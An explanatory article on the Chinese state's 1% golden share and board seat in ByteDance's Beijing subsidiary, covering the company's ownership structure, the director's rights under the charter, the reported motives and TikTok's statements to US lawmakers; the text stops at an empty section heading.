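# The Chinese state's 1% golden share in ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

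## What did the Chinese state buy in April 2021?

ByteDance is the Chinese technology company behind the short-video app TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and Toutiao, a news aggregator for users in China. On 30 April 2021, a state-owned company, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, took a 1% stake in ByteDance's subsidiary Beijing ByteDance Technology ("the Beijing unit"). It paid RMB 2 million (about $309,000) and gained one of the unit's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official of China's internet regulator.

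English-language reporters call this kind of holding a "golden share", meaning a small stake that carries rights far beyond its size. The official Chinese term is "special management share". What the state acquired depends on where the Beijing unit sits within ByteDance and what rights Chinese policy attaches to such shares.

### The Beijing unit's place in ByteDance

Outside investors hold shares in the group's parent, ByteDance Ltd., a Cayman Islands company. In March 2023 the group posted a chart of its structure, as of that February, on its website. *ByteDance releases first public update to corporate structure since 2020* (Oreskovic, 2023) describes the chart. TikTok Ltd. was one of seven subsidiaries of ByteDance Ltd. and had businesses in the United States, Singapore and Britain beneath it. A separate branch ran through Douyin Group in Hong Kong and was the chart's only direct link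 to mainland China. The Beijing unit, by then renamed, belonged to this branch. Contracts tied it to the parent, and unspecified "China State-Owned Enterprises" held 1% of it. The TikTok branch changed in January 2026, when TikTok's US data-security business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps about 19.9%, according to Contrary Research.

The Beijing unit matters because of its licences. According to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*, it holds the operating licences for the group's domestic apps and manages the group's publishing, news and video production. The Reuters reporters Yang and Goh, like ByteDance, say more narrowly that the unit holds "some of the licences" for Douyin and Toutiao.

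Chinese law bars foreign-owned companies from holding such licences. The main rules on online news date from 2017 and are translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). Article 7 forbids internet news services set up as joint ventures with foreign partners or as foreign-funded businesses. Article 6 requires an applicant for a licence to be a legal person established in China, with Chinese citizens as its head and its editor-in-chief (the executive responsible for what it may publish). Wang explains in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* that social media platforms host so much news that in principle they need this licence too. Practice has been looser, and Toutiao, which launched in 2012, obtained its news licence only in 2021. But ByteDance Ltd., whose investors include SoftBank's Vision Fund and the American firms Sequoia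 Capital and KKR, could not hold one in its own name.

Companies usually get around this barrier with a variable interest entity (VIE), a Chinese company that an offshore group controls through contracts instead of share ownership. The arrangement is easier to see at Weibo, a listed microblogging company with the same kind of structure and its own state shareholder, because ByteDance is private and has to disclose less. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the Cayman parent owns no equity in its Chinese VIEs. Four employees of Weibo or its parent Sina hold 99% of the main VIE, Beijing Weimeng, in stakes of 29.7%, 29.7%, 19.8% and 19.8%, and a state vehicle holds the remaining 1%.

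A set of agreements then gives the Weibo group what it would normally get from owning the shares. The employees pledge their shares to a group company and authorise it to vote on their behalf, while exclusive service and sales contracts tie the VIE's business to the group. Under American accounting rules, Weibo can count the VIEs' results as its own, and the VIEs brought in 85.9% of its revenue in 2025. Weibo warns investors that it may control the VIEs less effectively through such contracts than it would through ownership, and that no court has yet tested the contracts.

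The VIE arrangement also helps explain why sources appear to disagree about who owns the other 99% of the Beijing unit. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* stated in August 2021 that the "parent firm ByteDance" still held 99% of the equity. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* attributes a 99% stake in "Douyin Co. Ltd" to ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming. Zhang pledged that stake in January 2023 to a wholly foreign-owned company under Douyin Group.

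If "parent firm" means the Cayman company, the first statement cannot be right about share ownership. ByteDance's chart shows a contractual link, and a foreign-owned shareholder would conflict with the licensing rules. Corporate records from before the deal also support this. *Who Really Owns ByteDance* (Reale and Bingham, 2020) found that Zhang controlled most of the Chinese company's shares because China limits who may invest in internet firms, and that he had set up companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands to take in foreign money. Zhang's pledge is consistent with this, since share pledges are one of the standard VIE contracts and secure the group's hold on the shares while the founder remains the Chinese owner on paper.

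The company names are probably a second source of confusion. When several ByteDance companies changed their names in 2022, EqualOcean listed the Beijing unit separately from a "ByteDance Limited" that became "Douyin Limited". The China Project's "Douyin Co. Ltd" looks like Douyin Limited. If it is, Zhang may own the Beijing unit through a Chinese holding company that also had the ByteDance name in 2021, and the two 99% figures describe different stakes in the same chain of ownership. This is an inference from the names, but either way, Chinese owners hold the equity and ByteDance Ltd. controls the unit by contract.

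### Golden shares in Chinese policy

The idea began with state-owned companies. In 2013 the Communist Party's leadership adopted a reform programme that called for experiments with special management shares in important state-owned media enterprises, once these had become ordinary companies. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) interprets the purpose as letting these companies grow with private money without the state losing all control.

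Within three years regulators were planning to use the same tool in the other direction, to give the state a stake in private internet companies. In May 2016 the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette carried a report, based on unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the government might grant news licences in exchange for a board seat and at least 1% of the operator. The state's representatives would be able to monitor and block content, but would draw no dividends and stay out of other business decisions.

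The South China Morning Post reported a parallel plan for video sites, under which state firms might buy stakes of up to 10% and gain the right to oversee production and decision-making. International Business Times attributed the plan to the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio, Film and Television, then China's media regulator, and put the stakes at 1% to 10%.

In 2016, China's media regulator advised state groups taking special management shares to demand at least a 1% stake, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a January 2023 Financial Times report also published by The Irish Times. This is the clearest statement of what the state wanted from these stakes, and the terms at the Beijing unit followed it closely. The advice placed no legal duty on the company.

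Companies had reasons to resist. Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms* reported in October 2017 that some expected the scheme to fizzle out, partly because shareholders might sue and partly because of the cost. A 1% stake in Tencent, the listed owner of the messaging app WeChat, would have cost more than $4 billion. The ByteDance deal avoided the cost problem because a stake in the subsidiary that holds the licences is far cheaper than a stake in the parent. It also gives the state a board seat at the company bound by the licensing rules.

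Whatever legal force the arrangement has comes from China's rules on internet news services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them in May 2017, and they took effect on 1 June. They apply to anyone who offers news to the public through websites, apps, blogs, microblogs, messaging tools or live streams. "News" here means reports and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and other public affairs, and on sudden events in society. Providers need a licence to gather such news, reprint it or run a platform that spreads it. Only news organisations and bodies under the propaganda authorities can get a licence to gather news, so a private company such as ByteDance can at most get licences to reprint and host it.

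Article 6 covers special management shares in a single sentence. Providers "meeting conditions" are to be subject to a special management share system, and the CAC is to write the implementing rules separately. The sentence doesn't specify the conditions, the percentage or who should hold the share, and it doesn't mention a board seat or a right to review content. It is separate from the article's six numbered requirements for a licence, so the text does not make a state shareholding a condition of getting one.

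The 2017 rules give golden shares in online news companies a regulatory basis and let the CAC decide how they work and which companies they apply to. Sayari's summary, that the rules order "all" internet news providers to adopt the system, goes further than the wording. The text alone does not establish that the Beijing unit had to give up 1% of its equity, let alone a board seat. However, Article 17 requires a licensed provider to take any major change in its shareholding back to the authority that issued its licence, so it could not bring in a new shareholder of this kind without the regulator's involvement.

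Sayari points out that Chinese company records have no category for golden shares. The public register shows a small shareholder and a new director, much as it would for any minority investor. Analysts therefore look for clues, such as a holding of exactly 1%, a state body further up the chain of ownership, or a new director with a government background. The evidence is better for ByteDance, because the Beijing subsidiary's articles of association set out special rights for the state's director.

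### The buyer and its three owners

The South China Morning Post translated WangTouZhongWen's name as "Internet Investment Chinese (Beijing) Technology", and Sayari translated it as "Online Investment Chinese". Bloomberg's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021), which drew on the corporate database Tianyancha, lists the company's owners as the China Internet Investment Fund (CIIF), the national broadcaster China Media Group, and the investment arm of the Beijing municipal government.

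Of the owners, CIIF has the closest tie to regulators. The CAC and the finance ministry set it up in 2016 or 2017 (accounts differ). State-owned banks and companies supplied the money, and the fund's target size was RMB 100 billion. Much of its activity looks like ordinary technology investment. In August 2021 its website listed 40 projects, and its holdings included the artificial intelligence company SenseTime and the trucking platform Full Truck Alliance.

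The CAC licenses online news and oversees all online content. Wang notes that it also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that President Xi Jinping leads. The CAC decides whether a ByteDance app may carry news, and through CIIF it also has an interest in one of the unit's shareholders.

CIIF shares ownership of the vehicle that bought the ByteDance stake with a broadcaster and a city government, but published accounts do not give the size of each owner's share. Some accounts omit the other two owners. The China Project attributes the whole 1% to CIIF, and the South China Morning Post calls the buyer a unit under the fund. That would be accurate for Weibo, where CIIF is the sole owner of the vehicle that took 1% in April 2020. Sayari found that the companies holding such stakes in ByteDance, Weibo and Alibaba have ties to the same people, whom it describes as probable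 CAC officials. This suggests that the regulator's side takes the lead, though it is weaker evidence than a breakdown of the shares would be.

### What RMB 2 million paid for

Registered capital is the sum that shareholders commit to a Chinese company, as entered in the public register. In April 2021 the Beijing unit raised its registered capital from RMB 10 million to RMB 200 million. KrASIA reports that WangTouZhongWen invested RMB 2 million as part of that increase, which gave the state company 1% of the total. The existing side was left with RMB 198 million, or 99%, made up of the original 10 million and 188 million of the new capital. The state paid one yuan for each yuan of registered capital, with no premium.

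The state appears to have subscribed for new equity in the subsidiary, which means the subsidiary itself received the money. The subsidiary's capital went up, and the state's payment matches its portion of the new total. If an existing shareholder had sold its shares, that shareholder would have received the money and the capital would have stayed the same. Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post both nevertheless wrote that ByteDance or its unit "sold" the stake.

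The size of the capital increase affected WangTouZhongWen's stake. If it had put in its RMB 2 million at the same rate and no one else had added capital, it would have owned 2 million out of 12 million, or about 17%. On those terms, it would have needed only about RMB 101,000 to get 1%.

At face value, the deal valued the entire Beijing subsidiary at RMB 200 million, or about $31 million. Analysts valued all of ByteDance at $100 billion to $125 billion in August 2020, according to Reale and Bingham. One per cent of the lower figure is $1 billion, more than 3,000 times what the state paid.

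The state bought a stake in the Beijing subsidiary, not the Cayman parent, so the low price was not a discount on ByteDance as a whole. ByteDance's valuation is for the parent, which receives profits from the Chinese operating companies. The Beijing subsidiary holds licences, and the group can move the subsidiary's earnings elsewhere by contract.

Earlier golden shares confirm that RMB 2 million was a nominal price. State investors paid RMB 70 million for 1% of the news app Yidian Zixun, Fox Business reported, citing an unnamed source. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, agreed to pay RMB 7.2 million for 1.5% of Beijing Tiexue, which runs a nationalistic military forum. That price implies a value of RMB 480 million for Tiexue, more than twice the RMB 200 million implied for ByteDance's Beijing unit, which holds licences for Douyin, an app with over 600 million users.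 The payment to ByteDance's unit made WangTouZhongWen a shareholder, with rights set out in the company charter.

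## What can the state's director decide?

WangTouZhongWen owns 1% of the Beijing subsidiary but appoints one of its three directors, which gives the state a third of the board's votes. The other two directors can outvote the state's director on ordinary business, but they need that director's approval to replace the editor-in-chief, who is responsible for what Douyin and Toutiao publish.

### Wu Shugang

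The director, Wu Shugang, joined China's education ministry in 2007 and has worked mostly in propaganda, according to the South China Morning Post, which drew on government websites and official media. Wu later moved to the CAC and for several years headed its division supervising online commentary. In that job, Wu visited companies around China to lead study sessions on the Party and Xi Jinping, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in January 2023. The report also quoted a post from about a decade earlier on Wu's personal Weibo account, wishing that "one day I can cut off the dog head" of Chinese liberals with Western values. Neither newspaper mentions any business experience.

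Sayari writes Wu's name in Chinese as 吴述纲, while The China Project writes it as 吴树刚. Both are pronounced "Wu Shugang", so one is probably a mix-up of characters that sound alike. Sayari works from Chinese company records, which is a reason to prefer its version, but only the register entry or an official CAC page could confirm which is correct. Until then, it is safer to search Chinese records for both versions.

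The choice of a CAC official as director suggests that the CAC, the regulator behind CIIF, leads the state's side, even though CIIF has only a minority stake in WangTouZhongWen. According to registry data in the South China Morning Post, a CIIF subsidiary owns 40% of WangTouZhongWen, while a fund under the Beijing city government and a company under the state broadcaster own 30% each. If votes follow shares, those two could together outvote the CIIF subsidiary.

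### The rights in the company charter

The Information's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance by Quietly Taking Stake, China Board Seat* reported in August 2021 that the state had a right to one of three board seats, citing corporate records and people with knowledge of the matter. A register entry can show that Wu is a director, but not what Wu may decide. The details of Wu's powers come from the unit's charter, which the Financial Times saw. The table lists the provisions as The Irish Times published them.

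| Matter | Right of the state's director | Can the other two directors decide without the state's director? |
|---|---|---|
| Business strategy and investment plans | A say | Probably |
| Mergers and acquisitions | A say | Probably |
| Allocation of profits | A say | Probably |
| The top three executives and their pay | A vote | Probably |
| Appointing or dismissing the editor-in-chief | Approval required | No |
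| Content safety committee | Chairs it or names its chair | Not on who chairs it |
| Board meetings | Can call one at any time, on top of at least one a quarter | They cannot prevent a meeting |

The newspaper reported that the other directors can outvote Wu on "some issues" but did not list them, so any conclusion about what Wu can decide is at best probable.

Wu probably does not vote on who runs ByteDance worldwide, although the newspaper described the three executives as the "group's". The charter belongs to the Beijing unit, and a subsidiary's board does not normally choose its parent's managers. In *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Wei (2023) describes the same power more narrowly. People close to the unit told Wei that the state's director can vote on the subsidiary's own personnel decisions and pay, and on its plans to invest or sell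 assets.

Wei's account, based on interviews, and the Financial Times report, based on documents, both describe a director who has an ordinary vote on corporate matters and a stronger right over content.

### Voting on a board of three

Usually each director has one vote and a simple majority decides, though press accounts of the charter do not give this board's voting rule. Under the usual rule, the other two directors can outvote Wu on a merger or an investment if they agree. Wu's vote decides the outcome only if they disagree.

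Under these assumptions, a decision on the editor-in-chief needs the votes of a majority of the three directors, including Wu. Wu can block a candidate the other two support, but needs the vote of at least one of them to appoint someone.

The director can veto the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief, which is a weaker power than press reports describe. The Irish Times says Wu has the right to appoint the chief censor, its term for the editor-in-chief, and Business Insider India repeats this as an ability to "appoint and dismiss". But the clause that the Financial Times quoted reads: "Appointing or dismissing the editor in chief requires approval from [WangTouZhongwen's] director." Under this clause, someone else proposes the candidate. The charter may contain another clause that lets Wu nominate a candidate, but the Financial Times did not quote one.

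In practice, Wu's veto could come close to a power to choose the editor-in-chief. Wu can reject candidates until the company proposes someone acceptable. ByteDance would find it hard to leave the post empty, because an applicant for a news licence must have an editor-in-chief. The veto also covers dismissal, so the company cannot remove an editor-in-chief whom Wu wants to keep.

How secure the veto is depends on who can amend the charter. Holders of 99% of a company's equity could ordinarily rewrite its charter unless the charter protects the minority shareholder, and the published provisions do not show whether this one does. ByteDance would have little reason to try, because the CAC also decides whether the company's apps may carry news.

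Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the state's investments in Sina (Weibo's parent) and ByteDance let the government veto important corporate decisions. The reported provisions of ByteDance's charter include a veto only over the editor-in-chief. Zhang was speaking of both companies together, and the evidence for wider vetoes is stronger for Weibo. The state investor there also names one of three directors and can veto "certain matters", according to Asia Business Daily's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

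The terms of golden shares seem to vary between companies. Sayari cites a November 2022 Reuters report in which Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival, said that the state broadcaster holding 1% of its Chinese unit had no veto over its business.

### The other two directors

The arithmetic depends on the other directors voting together against Wu, so it matters who they are. The South China Morning Post wrote in August 2021 that Wu would join "other company directors like" Zhang Lidong, Zhang Fuping and Xiao Jinmei. That makes four directors including Wu, but The Information, Bloomberg and the charter all give a board of three.

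The charter is the best evidence for the number of seats. The newspaper took at least some of its information from Tianyancha, and such corporate databases list supervisors and managers alongside directors. One of the three people the newspaper named may have been a supervisor or manager. This would explain the mismatch, but it is an inference.

Zhang Lidong is almost certainly a director, since the newspaper also identified Zhang as the unit's chairman and legal representative. ByteDance (2020) made Zhang Lidong chairman of its China business in March 2020, in charge of strategy, legal affairs, public affairs, finance and other work outside product development. The remaining seat belongs either to Xiao Jinmei, a senior executive responsible for human resources, or to Zhang Fuping, the editor-in-chief. Sayari writes in the caption to its chart of the company's officers that Wu "joined Zhang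 Fuping", which is slight evidence that the seat is Zhang Fuping's.

If Xiao has the seat, the board has two company executives and one official, and the executives would probably vote together. Sayari describes Zhang Fuping as both secretary of ByteDance's Communist Party committee and editor-in-chief, and the company cannot dismiss its editor-in-chief unless Wu agrees. If he has the seat instead, he might side with Wu against the chairman, and Wu would then have a majority on ordinary business too. No published account reports such a vote, but this possibility means "two against one" may understate the state's influence.

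### Control over content

The Irish Times also states that the charter gave Wu "the power to control the content" on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. Wei reports, citing people close to the unit, that the director has "veto rights over content" on apps including Douyin. Both statements fit the official advice of 2016 that state investors should demand a right to review content.

The provisions the Financial Times reported are narrower. They cover the choice of editor-in-chief and the chair of the content safety committee, but none gives Wu the right to remove a particular video or article. Wei's sources may have known of a clause that does, or they may have meant Wu's influence through the editor-in-chief and the committee.

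The director's power therefore depends largely on the committee, about which little is public. The newspaper did not report how many members it has, how they vote, or whether the editor-in-chief must follow its decisions. If the committee writes the moderation rules for Douyin and Toutiao, its chair regularly helps decide what hundreds of millions of people can see, but the chair has much less power if the committee only advises. Douyin has too many posts for one director to review individually, so any influence over content would have to work mainly through rules and senior staff.

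Wu also does not have to chair the committee, because the charter lets the state's director name someone else as chair. The state could then have a representative in routine content work who is not registered as a director.

### How Wu has used the seat

There is little evidence of how Wu acts as a director. The China Project writes that "other reports suggest" Wu rarely attends meetings and that ByteDance usually deals with the CAC directly. The plural "reports" is misleading, because the claim comes from one unnamed source in a Reuters report that Euronews (2021) carried on 16 December 2021. The same source said that Wu has an office in one of ByteDance's Beijing buildings, and that officials on company boards need not have a direct effect on daily operations.

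The remark is limited evidence because Wu had been on the board for only about seven and a half months when it was made. If the board met once a quarter, the minimum under the charter, it would have met only two or three times by then. So if the source meant board meetings, "rarely" describes a very small number of them. The source may instead have meant the company's internal meetings more generally, in which case an outside director's absence is less surprising.

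Low attendance also weakens Wu's influence over investment plans more than the veto over the editor-in-chief. A director who misses a meeting normally loses the chance to argue and vote on a plan. But the company needs Wu's approval for an editor-in-chief whether or not Wu attends, and executives may avoid proposing anyone they expect Wu to reject, which outsiders would not see.

Wu may have had no occasion to use the veto formally. The South China Morning Post identified Zhang Fuping as editor-in-chief in August 2021, and Sayari did the same in February 2024. If Zhang held the post throughout, Wu had no successor to approve in that period. None of these accounts describes Wu casting a vote, blocking a candidate or having an item removed.

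The seat may be more useful for information than for votes. Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School told The China Project that the government sometimes wants insight into a company and access to it, which "doesn't mean control. It means a seat at the table." She added that researchers do not know systematically how the Party's presence inside firms affects their decisions. The direct contact between ByteDance and the CAC also suggests that the seat's importance is modest, because the regulator can make demands without going through the board. Jeffrey Towson, a former professor at Peking University, made a similar point in a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished, saying that in Chinese media the state can be involved and exert control without owning anything.

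### Who holds the seat now

In March 2023 Wei wrote that the "current" state director came from the CAC bureau that oversees data security and algorithm governance, but did not name the person. Two months earlier the Financial Times had named Wu as the director and said Wu had previously worked on online commentary. Either Wu had changed jobs within the CAC or someone else had taken the seat.

A change of job is more likely. In February 2024 Sayari still described Wu as the state's appointee, mentioned no successor, and recorded WangTouZhongWen's 1% stake in the unit under its new name, Beijing Douyin Information Service. Neither the seat nor the stake has been confirmed since then. A new director would probably have the same veto, because the clause on the editor-in-chief refers to WangTouZhongWen's director and does not name Wu.

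## How did the stake become public, and why was it taken?

ByteDance did not announce the deal. China's company register recorded the change on 30 April 2021, and foreign reporters wrote about it three and a half months later. The CAC did not answer when Yang and Goh asked in August 2021 about the purpose of the stake, or when Wei sought comment in 2023. Explanations of the motive come from unnamed sources, outside analysts and ByteDance.

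### From the register to the press

The Information, an American technology publication, first reported the stake on 16 August 2021. Reuters relayed the report the same day, citing Tianyancha for the 1% shareholding. Its evidence that the government had the right to appoint a director came from two people who knew of the arrangement.

Other news organisations confirmed the stake within a day, by 17 August, without relying on The Information's unnamed sources. Nikkei Asia, whose article KrASIA republished, found the shareholder and its RMB 2 million investment in the official register, and a ByteDance spokesperson confirmed it. Bloomberg found Wu Shugang's name in Tianyancha, and its own source said ByteDance had negotiated for the state to invest in the Beijing unit instead of the holding company.

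The South China Morning Post wrote that local Chinese media, which it did not name, had "initially flagged" the deal. No earlier Chinese report is known. The Information wrote that nobody had reported the stake before, and Reuters, Bloomberg and Nikkei all credited The Information with the story. Both accounts could be true if a Chinese outlet ran a brief notice of the new shareholder without explaining who owned it, but this is a guess.

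By 17 August, details of ByteDance's board and its organisational chart had also disappeared from the company's website, according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper did not say when ByteDance removed them, so the removal may have been unrelated to the story. US Senator Marco Rubio responded to the news by asking President Biden to ban TikTok. Verdict reported his request and wrote that the Chinese government had bought into TikTok's parent company, although the stake is in ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary.

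### What the company register can show

The official register (the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System) and the commercial database Tianyancha list a company's shareholders, registered capital and directors. They give directors' names but not their employers, so reporters had to look elsewhere for Wu's background. Sayari had the same difficulty with the e-commerce company Alibaba, where a subsidiary gained a director named Zhou Mo around the time the state took a golden share in January 2023. A mid-level CAC official has the same name, which strongly suggests but does not prove that they are the same person.

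The state's special rights are in the company charter, which none of these August 2021 reports quoted. Beijing's company registrar, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation, probably has a copy, since it tells companies in its current filing guide to submit an amended charter when the sums committed by shareholders change. But the public learned of the veto over the editor-in-chief only in January 2023, when the Financial Times described documents it had seen.

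Listed companies have to disclose more than ByteDance does, though they don't always do so plainly. Weibo told the US securities regulator that its state shareholder has the right to a board seat. But in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing, a note to Weibo's ownership chart describes the same shareholder only as "a third-party minority stake holder".

The register also gives the date of registration, which may be long after the parties reached a deal. Reuters reported in December 2021 that a golden share can take a year or longer to appear in public records.

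### The reported agreement of 2019

The same Reuters article said that ByteDance had agreed to the golden share in late 2019, about a year and a half before registration. One unnamed source supplied the date, and ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment. The China Project takes the date from Reuters, so it is not a second source. Reuters did not report whether the 2019 agreement already covered the price, the board seat and the rights in the charter.

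No document confirms the late 2019 date, but circumstantial evidence makes it plausible. The South China Morning Post found that WangTouZhongWen was established in July 2019, a few months before the reported agreement, with RMB 10 million in registered capital. This does not show that its owners created it for ByteDance, since the ByteDance stake required only a fifth of that capital. Late 2019 is also close to the Weibo deal, which a sister vehicle completed in April 2020.

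| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | China's media regulator advises state groups to ask for 1%, a board seat and content review | Financial Times report |
| June 2017 | Rules that mention special management shares take effect | Text of the rules |
| July 2019 | State bodies set up WangTouZhongWen | Company records |
| Late 2019 | ByteDance agrees to a golden share | One unnamed source |
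| April 2020 | A state vehicle takes 1% of Weibo's main Chinese unit | Weibo's US filing |
| August 2020 | The US president orders ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business | News reports |
| Late 2020 | China's crackdown on technology companies begins | News reports |
| April 2021 | WangTouZhongWen's 1% of the Beijing unit enters the register | Company records |

If the 2019 date is right, neither the American order nor the crackdown can have caused ByteDance's original agreement. The Weibo deal supports the same conclusion because it also came before both events, and this evidence does not depend on an unnamed source. Later events could still have affected when ByteDance completed its deal, or on what terms.

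### Licences and control of content

The 2019 date best fits the explanation that the stake helped ByteDance get news licences. Officials had discussed trading licences for stakes since 2016, and the Reuters source who gave the 2019 date said companies had been led to understand that accepting a stake would help them get licences. Reuters reported that Toutiao and three other news apps (Yidian Zixun, Qutoutiao and Sina News) got licences within two years of agreeing to golden shares.

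Two years is a long time, and Reuters did not report what happened to companies that refused, so this pattern cannot prove that the shares led to the licences. Accounts also differ on how firm the condition was. The Reuters source called a stake helpful, while ByteDance told Wei that its subsidiary had to accept one. These accounts could both be true if the condition was not written into the 2017 rules, because the CAC could withhold a licence until a company agreed. However, ByteDance benefits from this explanation, since it makes the stake a matter of Chinese licensing unrelated to TikTok.

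In a 2025 essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms*, the media scholar Angela Xiao Wu argues that many private platforms "conceded certain decision-making powers to the state" to obtain "news data streams", which she calls a key business asset. The state still holds majority stakes in China's news media, so a private app that wants a steady supply of news depends on the state for the articles as well as the licence. Her argument fits the news aggregator Toutiao better than Douyin, where users post their own videos. The center adds that golden shares have ended up limiting companies' ability to profit from global markets. Rubio's reaction is an example of the difficulties a stake can cause abroad.

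Wei writes that companies have little choice when a government body wants a stake. But in January 2023 the NZ Herald carried a Financial Times report that executives at the video site Bilibili were pushing for a state entity in Shanghai to buy into one of its subsidiaries. If Bloomberg's source is right that ByteDance negotiated over which company would take the investment, then ByteDance had some room to bargain, even though it may have been unable to refuse.

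Licensing explains why ByteDance agreed to the stake. For the state, the stake was part of an effort to increase oversight of all social media and news, investors and corporate lawyers told The Information for a second article. That effort began well before the crackdown. The Party had long controlled newspapers and broadcasters, and it was trying to catch up after news apps began to spread politically sensitive and sensational stories.

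The same investors and lawyers correctly expected Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou to face similar demands. Sayari records that the state took 1% stakes in a Kuaishou unit in late 2022 and an Alibaba unit in January 2023, and a golden share in a Tencent unit in October 2023. At Alibaba, the state took its stake in a digital-media subsidiary rather than the main shopping business, and used it to tighten control of content on the streaming service Youku and the browser UCWeb. This choice suggests that content was the main concern.

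Reuters reported that officials had extended golden shares beyond content companies to those with strategically important data. One source said CIIF's holding in Full Truck Alliance was effectively a golden share. The fund bought that holding in about 2019 or 2020, so an interest in data may also have influenced the ByteDance deal from the start.

### The crackdown on technology companies

When the stake became public, China's crackdown on technology companies seemed the obvious explanation. The government had blocked the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group in late 2020, and had since opened investigations into Alibaba, the delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi. Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong-based partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Yang and Goh that the government feared technology companies were gaining too much data and power. He saw the stake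 as a move to rein them in. Bloomberg called the motive unclear and noted only that the deal coincided with the crackdown.

The overlap between the crackdown and the deal's completion in April 2021 is less significant if ByteDance agreed to the deal in 2019. The crackdown could have sped up completion, and Wei reports that golden-share deals became more frequent in the two years before March 2023. But a wait of about 18 months is consistent with what Reuters reported about registration, so the crackdown isn't needed to explain the date.

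The crackdown might also have changed the terms. The director has a say over investment plans, profits and executive pay, whereas the plans reported in 2016 would have kept the state's representatives out of business decisions. The two sides could have added these powers after 2019, but directors normally vote on such matters, so the powers may have come with the board seat.

### The attempt to force a sale of TikTok

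On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell or spin off TikTok's US business within 90 days, according to a CNBC report quoted in HKU's *ByteDance 字節跳動*. People involved in Chinese policy discussions told Wei that after this attempt to force a sale, the leadership used golden shares to keep technology out of foreign hands. They said the stake in the Beijing unit was "partly intended" to give the government a say in what happens to TikTok's algorithm, which selects the videos each user sees.

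Sayari makes a stronger claim, presenting the stake as a response to the forced-sale attempt without the word "partly". It attributes this to "media reports" but cites only Wei's article, so it is not independent support. The evidence for the TikTok motive is therefore the account of Wei's unnamed sources, who described it as only part of the reason.

The order came at least seven months after ByteDance reportedly agreed to the stake. Both accounts can be right if the leadership found a new use for a deal already under way and pressed to complete it. Alternatively, Wei's sources, speaking in 2023, may have attributed the original decision to a concern that became important later.

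China could use export restrictions to block a transfer of the algorithm without a golden share or a director at a subsidiary. *TikTok, ByteDance, and their ties to the Chinese Communist Party* (Lee, Luttrell and colleagues, 2023), a submission to an Australian Senate committee, lists export restrictions separately from the golden share among the Party's means of control over the company.

Wu, the state-appointed director, reportedly held a post in 2023 at the CAC bureau for data security and algorithm governance. That is consistent with a state interest in algorithms, but it is weak evidence of why the state took the stake, because Wu's earlier work was on online commentary. Douyin and Toutiao also rely on recommendation algorithms, so the bureau had reasons unrelated to TikTok to be interested in the Beijing subsidiary.

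### Access as a motive

Meg Rithmire argues that the state takes these stakes for several reasons, and she sees a board seat as a way to gain access more than control. She told The China Project that the arrangement was "pretty typical" for technology and media firms, whereas Bloomberg had called a government-appointed director at a private technology company highly unusual. In her account, the practice started with online news magazines, when officials grew nervous about new kinds of media and wanted to know what these companies were doing.

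The China Project's article describes several possible aims. The Party may want to influence what a platform shows its users, or to see the finances of a company it does not trust. Such distrust led to many state purchases after the 2015 stock market crash exposed lending and technology that officials had not understood. In other cases the state finances a company to get it to pursue a particular goal.

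The state is unlikely to have taken the stake to steer ByteDance through funding, because RMB 2 million is far too little for that. The director's veto over the editor-in-chief is consistent with a wish to influence content, and the board seat as a whole is consistent with a wish for information. Ivan Platonov, an analyst at the research company EqualOcean, told Nikkei that newer technology companies were in many ways a "black box" to the Chinese state.

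## What has ByteDance said, and does the stake reach TikTok?

ByteDance has said since August 2021 that the state's stake concerns only the company's business in China. The Beijing unit owns no part of TikTok, so the state's 1% gives it no formal rights over the app. ByteDance has disclosed little about what the unit supplies to the rest of the group, so it is harder to tell whether the stake could affect TikTok indirectly.

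### Statements in 2021 and 2022

When the stake became public, a ByteDance representative told Yang and Goh that the Beijing unit "only relates to some of ByteDance's China-market video and information platforms". The quoted reply did not mention the state's director.

That October, House Energy and Commerce Republicans (2021) wrote to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew. They correctly stated that the stake and the board seat were in ByteDance's Chinese entity, and asked whether the Chinese government had told TikTok to censor anything or had sought data on American users.

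At a Senate hearing the same month, Senator Ted Cruz asked about TikTok's privacy policy, which lets the app share users' data within its "corporate group". According to CBS News' *Cruz pushes TikTok over company's ties to China*, TikTok's head of public policy, Michael Beckerman, accepted that ByteDance belonged to this group. When Cruz asked repeatedly whether the Beijing unit did too, Beckerman would not say, and replied that the unit "has no affiliation with TikTok".

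That reply was overstated. The Beijing unit and TikTok both belong to the group under ByteDance Ltd., and companies with a common parent are affiliates in the ordinary sense.

In June 2022 nine senators asked TikTok whether the Chinese government had a stake or a board seat in the Beijing unit. TikTok (2022) confirmed the 1% stake in a letter signed by Chew. The letter stated that the unit neither owned nor controlled any TikTok entity and that its employees faced restrictions on access to US user databases. It added that the Chinese government had no right to appoint directors, and no other specific rights, at any company in TikTok's chain of ownership or control. On the board seat, the letter named the directors of ByteDance Ltd. but did not mention the state's director at the Beijing unit, whose board the senators had asked about.

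### The change of name

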